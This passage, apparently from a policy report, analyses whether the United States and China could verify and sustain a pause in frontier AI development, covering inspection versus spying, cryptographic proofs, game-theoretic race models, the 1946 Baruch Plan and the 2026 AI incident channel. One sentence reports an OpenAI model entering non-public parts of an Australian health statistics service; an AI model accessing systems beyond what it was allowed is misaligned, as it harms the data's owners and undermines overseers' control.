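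Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category for inspections. A military AI system may look like a civilian one unless inspectors can study its inner workings, and AMC Insights notes that the military can re-task a logistics model to choose targets. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies, because harmful actions are easier to observe than possession. But a rival can then respond only after the harm has occurred.

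A data centre is easier to inspect than a model. Daley places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are visible industrial sites but mix many kinds of work. What inspectors need to find out also depends on the rule. Under a ban on military AI, they would have to learn the purpose of each model, while under a compute threshold for all training runs, they would only have to measure the amount of computing. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles in the interwar years. Inspectors would not have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. A compute limit would likewise be easier to check because it covers everyone, but commercial developers would bear part of the cost.

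Integration is the harder problem for data centres, because one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who count its chips and measure their use could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. That would make them more like nuclear plants, which inspectors can visit without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. This would be much easier for new buildings than for existing ones.

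### Better monitoring also means better spying

New technology could let inspectors detect more violations while seeing less sensitive information, but Daley thinks it could also expose secrets, because the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract them from harmless-looking reports. A series of reports on chip use may reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and gaps in the series may reveal how reliable the hardware is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. The inspected government also has to consider that its rival may store the data and analyse it years later with much better AI.

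Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences hands over less data. Its rival, now less sure that the government is complying, asks for more access or improves its analysis. Better analysis reveals more from each piece of data, which gives the inspected government a stronger reason to withhold it and can make an agreement harder to reach.

Vaynman had argued earlier, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), that inspected states need "demonstrable control", meaning proof that the other side can collect only what the two have agreed. Human inspectors offer little of it. The host can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but cannot stop them from looking around or show what they remember. A fixed camera with a known resolution offers more. AI monitoring offers little, because the government using it would have to reveal how the system works to prove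 what it can infer, and even the developers may be unable to explain this fully. Vaynman adds that well-known, even outdated, instruments can be easier to accept. By the same reasoning, rivals might accept a simple power meter on a building more readily than AI that analyses the network traffic inside, even if the meter detects less.

Nobody has measured how strong Daley's feedback loop is, but it should be weaker where the information is already public. Vaynman points out that once anyone can buy satellite images of a military base, an inspection no longer reveals where the base is. Inspecting a large data centre that researchers have already mapped wouldn't reveal its location either, though it could still expose the work done inside.

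Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Inspection systems should use technical and institutional means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what its rival collected, kept and disclosed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies more on promises. It obliges an international agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but it also supports separate American and Chinese verification teams with access to monitoring data and inspection results. Neutral inspectors help only if the rival's own analysts cannot see what the inspectors collect, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows that this is hard to guarantee.

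### Can cryptography separate proof from secrets?

In principle, cryptography could provide the separation that Daley wants. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that judges whether an employee is fit for work. The employer could check the judgement without seeing the medical records behind it. A developer might similarly prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without showing anyone the model or the data.

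Proofs of this kind still take too much computation for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation to check a finished model's answers. The operator commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a few entries that the verifier picks at random. The record takes far less time to produce than a leading type of full proof. But the method does not cover training, and its security depends on statistical differences between models, which nobody has proved always exist.

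Another option is to use the protected areas of a chip that Scher and Thiergart suggest for safety tests. Each produces a signed hash of its software, so outsiders can confirm which program will handle their data. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that this helps only if they trust the program, because software they have not examined could copy the data out. An article in Lawfare, however, reports that the non-profit organisation OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have shown how several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on one another's private data. But these organisations were working together, whereas a rival state might attack the chip.

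*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design meant to work without a chip that both sides trust. The design relies on network taps, and each side would rerun some of the declared work on computers it trusts. The two sides would cross-check the results and share them under strict controls. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace these reruns if they ever became practical.

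Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty, because radiation measurements detailed enough to confirm that an object is a real warhead might also reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that both sides then have to trust the barrier, which might leak data or fake the result. The paper's own method collects much less data, only counts of neutrons at selected energies. If inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead, they also need the reference to be genuine, so they might take it from a randomly chosen weapon in service.

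Cryptography has the same limit in a data centre. It can prove a statement about a declared run but cannot show that the government declared every data centre. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but doubts that this shows how a whole inspection system would hold up against a hostile state. Even with a perfect proof, governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

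*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the history of three types of nuclear agreement. It argues that if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of checking AI could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

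### Who decides what is good enough?

Even if both governments agreed on what inspectors could detect, they might disagree about whether that was enough. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence can show how small a violation instruments will detect and how often they raise false alarms, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, in 1963 Moscow offered three test-ban inspections a year and Washington asked for seven.

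Opponents of a treaty can exploit real uncertainty. A country can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Whether this would hide the test depends on the rock, the construction and any other traces left behind. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the best conditions for cheating and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the technique was and what a country risked if caught.

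A compute threshold would invite the same dispute. If inspectors could not account for a tenth of a large cluster's work, supporters could argue that few governments would risk their reputation for so little extra computing. Opponents could reply that the unexplained work might add up to a whole forbidden training run within a year. Better instruments would reduce the unexplained share, but opponents could then demand that inspectors find smaller clusters or respond faster. Domestic politics feeds Daley's loop in this way, because each new demand requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

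Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that it causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Their argument explains opponents who sincerely fear cheating, but not those who want no agreement at all and will keep finding faults. The Soviet change of mind in the 1980s also shows that the severity of the trade-off is partly a political judgement. The generals said inspections would endanger the country, but their political leaders decided that most of the secrets were merely embarrassing.

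Daley suggests that rival governments settle some of these questions before bargaining begins. They could agree on what counts as a serious breach and jointly test inspection systems against ways of cheating that both consider realistic. A panel that both sides trust could then publish how much cheating each system detects and how much sensitive information it leaks, without explaining how to evade it. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades on similar tests of systems for detecting nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that agencies, companies and independent scientists in each country could start on their own.

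## When would a country rather race than accept a pause?

Even if inspectors could catch every forbidden training run without learning anything else, some governments would refuse to pause because they expect to do better by racing. Their reasons depend on whether they are ahead or behind.

### Ahead and behind

The leading country may expect its advantage to last, because AI systems that help build better AI systems could turn a small lead into a large one. Some writers think the winner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it unclear whether this is possible, because the leader would also have to avoid disastrous retaliation. But a government can still race for such an advantage, or fear that a rival will gain it, without being sure that it is achievable.

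Another leader might want to stop but see its lead as its only protection against a rival that keeps going. Gan, whose games were described earlier, also models how long that protection lasts. In his model, the follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. A leader that stopped alone would therefore stay ahead for 12 months instead of six.

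Slowing down alone can backfire. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader slows whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. The risk from its own AI falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the combined risk from both countries rises from 80 to 97 percent. This is because the rule delays the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. A leader that fears AI may therefore still refuse to slow down alone, though these percentages depend on an assumed 75 percent risk at full speed.

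A follower worries instead that a joint pause would freeze it in second place, and that the leader might pull further ahead once the pause ended. It has more reason to race if it expects to catch up and take the lead than if it expects the gap to widen, in which case a pause would stop the leader from extending its lead.

Two rival countries can both be optimistic about winning a race, and then both refuse a pause. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a similar case before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence but could not use it to change Russian minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. A government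 with an impressive unreleased AI model would have much the same difficulty convincing a rival of its strength.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Even rivals who agree about their relative strength can fail to reach a deal they both prefer if one of them will later have reason to break it, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon imagines two states in a dispute, one of which is about to grow stronger. They could settle on terms that both prefer to war, but the rising state will soon be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

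In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit this year, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 20 percent chance from next year on. War reduces its payoff by 1.

| Declining state's options | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
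| Take everything this year, then whatever the stronger rival allows | 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) = 1.9 |
| An even split that lasts forever | 5 |

Both states would prefer the even split to war, but the rising state would have no reason to honour the split after the first year. Even if the rising state gave up everything this year, the declining state would do better to attack. In general, the declining state attacks when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where the rising state's chance of winning grows from *p*₁ to *p*₂, *δ* is the weight on next year, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war.

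The declining state objects to the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack or doubt its rival's motives. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans too hard, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

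In an AI race, the leader is the rising state. It can promise not to exploit its future power, but the follower has to ask what would make the leader keep that promise later. During a pause, the follower can become the rising state if it secretly catches up. Repeated dealings help rivals cooperate on trade because a cheated state can retaliate in the next round, but they may not help here. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back, leaving him no chance to retaliate.

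A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting or giving away part of its new strength, but that is hard when the dispute is about the source of that strength. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, surprise attacks and bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced AI could be one of those things, because a country that gives up chips or training runs now may have less power to resist the next demand.

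### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. A new United Nations commission was to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect states that complied. On 14 June the American delegate, Baruch (1946), presented his government's terms to the commission in *The Baruch Plan*. The terms drew largely on an earlier American report, which proposed putting the technology under international ownership instead of outlawing the weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*.

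An International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium supplies. Countries could still have run research reactors and some power plants under licence. Inspection would have been much simpler because only the Authority could lawfully operate a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have had to work out what it was for. The Authority would also have had the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it knew enough to recognise misuse.

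The United States would disarm last. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share what it knew about production only when the control system was operating and the punishments for violations were in place. Until then, control would pass to the Authority in stages. Baruch said that a country needed more than words before it gave up "winning weapons".

He also wanted to stop the five great powers from using their UN vetoes to protect a violator. A state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left no time for long debates. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that the speech was well received but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

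The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June, lists its terms. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months and, within six months, pass laws to punish violations. A second proposal covered the control of peaceful uses.

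The Soviet order was therefore the reverse of the American one. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, another newspaper report on Papers Past, Gromyko thought that Washington greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would impose any necessary sanctions.

Each side had a serious objection. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, pointed out in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* that about thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had kept researching these weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without being able to tell whether Moscow was building its own.

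The Soviets replied that they could not negotiate fairly while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to pressure everyone else, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under the American plan, they would have had to open their mines and hand over their dangerous plants while the United States still had its bombs. Another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, later argued that the proposed authority would really be a trust run by the United States, which could always count on a majority of votes, according to a document held by the National Library of New Zealand.

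Neither side changed its position in the next six months, and the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted at the end of the year. A better sequence of steps might not have saved the talks. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United States would also still have known how to make atomic bombs after destroying the ones it had.

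An American offer to stop AI development once verification works would put China in a position similar to Moscow's in 1946. China would have to open its data centres first and trust the United States to decide later that the inspections were good enough.

### How long could a pause last?

Gan models when two countries would both join a pause and stick to it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses to pause or secretly advance. If monitoring detects cheating in time, the other country can restart its own programme.

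In the earlier example, where cooperation is worth 2.5 and racing 1.0, a country complies if its chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. How much monitoring that takes depends on the response window, the time a country has before a secret advance by its rival succeeds. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would expose a cheat. With a 12-month window, 0.032 times a month is enough, or about once in 31 months.

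A pause must also be worth the burden of monitoring it. In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 times the monthly rate of discovery to monitoring, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach the 32 percent chance of discovery needed to deter cheating. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence outweighs the gain from the pause.

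The window shrinks during the pause because the countries keep adding chips. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same frozen model as one that cheats on the first day, but it has more computing power and catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
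| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Gan then looks at two ways to make the pause last longer. In the first, the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this. His simulations suggest that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. When he applies the same cut to the game, the risk under cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, a 5.44-month window is enough, and the pause holds until month 25.5. In the second, monitoring costs half as much, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. From then on, a country that cheated would not have time to catch up before the planned pause ends at month 36, so the pause does not break down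 at month 31.8.

These dates move a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a contested race instead of half | 10.8 |
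| The leader's own secret advance also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

Gan says the dates follow from the inputs he chose and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He made up the figure for the burden of monitoring, and it leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose. He also assumes that a follower gains its prize as soon as it passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is very valuable.

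A more dangerous race can also make the pause harder to keep. The risk of catastrophe if both countries race is 40 percent in the game but 80 percent in Gan's simulations. At 80 percent, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. After six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

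### How far behind is China?

A leader's estimate of its own safety margin depends on how far behind its rival is, but published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | How far Chinese models trail American ones | An estimate by Emberson (2026), cited by Finke |
| 4–8 months | The follower's lag in a scenario | A judgement by the AI Futures Project; Gan uses six months |
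| 12 months | How long the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped | The same scenario |
| 6 months | How long a Chinese company might need if the United States paused alone | An estimate by Scher and colleagues |

Only the first figure describes the current gap between models. The others concern a future scenario or what would happen if the leader stopped. The same lag can also lead to very different catch-up times. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it relies mostly on diffusion, and six if it keeps pace through its own research. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months.

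The 12-month figure also implies that the follower's own research achieves only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. If Chinese developers do better than that without American ideas to learn from, the United States has less time to respond than the figure suggests.

### Terms for getting out

Countries may be more willing to join a pause if they know how it will end. Finke recommends that an agreement capping training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

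An end date should reassure a follower that it will not stay in second place forever. But developers who expect the agreement to end can spend its last months preparing to speed up as soon as it does. Finke also considers ending the pause only when certain events occur, but countries could manipulate some of these conditions. If the cap rose after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap in place could cause an accident. If it rose only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

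Finke recommends allowing early withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. That notice period is fairly short. The 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons required six months, and the 1922 naval treaty required two years. In a comparison of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten required more than four months.

In Gan's example, four months' notice would still give the leader time to react, because the follower needs 5.7 months to catch up even after a two-year pause. But notice helps only against a country that leaves openly. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI. States have disagreed about whether past withdrawals were legitimate, including North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

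### Can a leader reassure a weaker rival?

A follower might accept second place, with or without a pause, if it believed the leader would never use its advantage to threaten the follower's survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise this. They want to reduce the danger that a frightened rival attacks first, though researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is.

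A leading country could not prove its good intentions simply by spending money. Spending works as a costly signal only if an untrustworthy country would find it too expensive to imitate. But an aggressive leading country has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack, because it is waiting for a chance to dominate. It would spend as much as a peaceful country would and break its promise later. Public promises are weak evidence too, because a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has little reason to protect its reputation. The rival must also consider that the next president may want different things, or that power may change the current one.

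A better signal would ensure that a country tempted to break its promise would lose something valuable by doing so. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles Fearon's case of a rising state giving away some of its new strength, but a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back. Patell and Guest also consider building AI that refuses to help dominate other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that no secret model existed without the restriction.

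To reassure rivals, developers could already write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they train their models to follow, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Neither step would reassure a rival that was certain the United States could crush it and wanted to. But real governments are unlikely to be that certain, and modest reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking. It would also only need to last until the rival caught up. However, a new rule about AI weapons might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

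### When refusing is reasonable

A careful government could have good reasons to reject a pause of several years today. Inspectors cannot rule out hidden clusters, and a secret programme becomes faster as the pause goes on. Deterrence is also a weak standard for a country that could lose everything. By Gan's formula, keeping the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent or less would take about six times as much monitoring at the start as deterrence does, and more than three times as much as either country would pay for. A follower would also worry that the leader could break the deal later, when the follower could no longer respond.

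These are strong objections to a long pause that relies on today's inspection methods, but they are weaker against a short one. In Gan's example, half a year into the pause the follower still needs more than ten months to catch up, so the leader has time to correct a mistake. His simulations put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race and at 27 percent if both first pause for a year. If the leader pauses alone for a year, the chance is 29 percent, as long as the danger from both countries ends once either reaches the most advanced level. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after that, the chance rises to 94 percent, which is a good reason for the leader to insist that the follower join. None of this will persuade a government that thinks racing adds little danger.

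Waiting for better inspections is also risky, because a country that refuses to pause today might find that no workable pause is available when it changes its mind. In Barnett's assessment, a government can reverse its refusal to accept international verification, but algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Barnett therefore recommends that governments take relatively cheap steps now to preserve the option of a pause. Even a government that intends to keep racing could start tracking new chips while only a few factories make them.

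## Why have the United States and China agreed on warnings but not on limits to development?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government is known to have offered to limit its own training runs, let alone admit inspectors. One likely reason is that a warning system is useful even to a government that intends to win the AI race.

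In the earlier deadlock example, a country that expected to come out well ahead valued a race at 3.0 and mutual restraint at 2.5. Suppose an incident channel made the two governments less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. The race would then be worth about 3.1 and restraint about 2.6, so the country would set up the channel and keep racing. The September agreement is therefore weak evidence that either government wants restraint.

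### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the two governments' summaries, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

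Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement provided no way to verify compliance, and it probably required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine.

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, these meetings produced new trade arrangements, a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

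By then AI had become part of the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led an AI dialogue during trade consultations in New York (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The Chinese commerce ministry called it the first such dialogue, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent proposed the alert system in New York on 20 September. The talks there left out chip export controls, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two presidents approved the idea within a week.

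This arrangement gives AI the attention of senior officials who already meet regularly. It also ties the AI talks to a trade relationship that could break down for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House published its terms late on 25 September. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares those terms with the Chinese foreign ministry's version, and *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) gives the Chinese wording for the incident channel.

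| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |

The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". This could matter if the American term came to mean only the most advanced systems. An older model that disrupted a port would then count as an incident under the Chinese wording but perhaps not under the American one.

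A larger difference appeared in what Bessent expected the talks to cover. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. This is a more demanding topic than an exchange of testing methods and, unlike such an exchange, could lead to a shared safety standard.

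### What counts as an incident?

The White House did not explain which incidents would require a warning or what a warning should contain. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or how the side receiving a warning should respond.

Experts who spoke to VOA expect different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, who advises clients on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the same thing happened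 in China, it would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

A low threshold for warnings would give officials practice with minor cases and help them learn whether to believe each other. But each warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how badly its developer secured it. A high threshold would protect more secrets, but the channel might stay unused until a crisis.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly be told about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

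Triolo points out that each government first needs to require major AI companies at home to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sending warnings and probably appoint technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. He thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If one government fully explained how an AI agent broke into a power company, for example, the other would learn how to break into similar ones.

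Neither government has published a way to check whether the other reports what it should. If one kept an incident quiet, the other would find out only by discovering the intrusion on its own or through its intelligence agencies.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, who had attended, told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

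The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target. A general could satisfy the second by approving a whole campaign and letting software choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government has not said which version it means. The second version would probably require little that the two armed forces don't already do.

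The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

For now, Bessent's account is better evidence of what the Americans think they heard than of a rule China has accepted. He is a first-hand witness, and Chinese officials are not known to have contradicted him. But he was presenting the results of a presidential trip on television, and the American side did not publish the understanding in writing either. Both governments did put the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in writing, though it covered far fewer decisions.

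Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both sides define which decisions humans must make. Requiring only that a person be present would not prevent this, since an officer can approve a recommendation without having the time or information to question it. Liao also thinks nobody has worked out in enough detail how AI errors could start or prolong a war. It would be useful for the two governments to study this in a dialogue, even one with no power to set limits.

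### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, later said the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were still discussing the agenda and participants. No other outlet is known to have reported that date. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as due that month, so the Shenzhen summit had probably not replaced it.

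As of 4 December, neither government is known to have confirmed that the round took place, and no list of participants is public. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. A short delay would not mean much, but the 2024 Geneva talks ended without anyone announcing it.

Expectations for the round were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each country to describe how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Even that would help negotiators judge whether limits are possible.

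### Why the American government rejects limits

When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. In Shenzhen he added that "we have to watch it".

His administration had taken a similar position in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and let Chinese companies influence standards. A government that values dominance for its own sake may well be in deadlock.

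Bessent, by contrast, says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A government that wants a lead only for protection might accept limits that also stopped China from building more dangerous models. But a cap on new training would not remove the Chinese models already in use, so the United States would still want good defences against them.

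Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments may therefore be too optimistic to settle, as Russia and Japan were in 1904.

Some American politicians want much stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But the president conducts the negotiations, and Trump has two years left in office.

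### What the Chinese government objects to

The Chinese government says it supports international AI rules. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the United Nations should play a central part in them and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

The rules China describes mostly protect a country's right to develop AI. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, language clearly aimed at American chip controls.

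Chinese officials repeated these objections in November. Foreign minister Wang Yi asked American visitors for more dialogue on AI and criticised the tendency to treat technology as a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later, Mao Ning responded to a reporter's question about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

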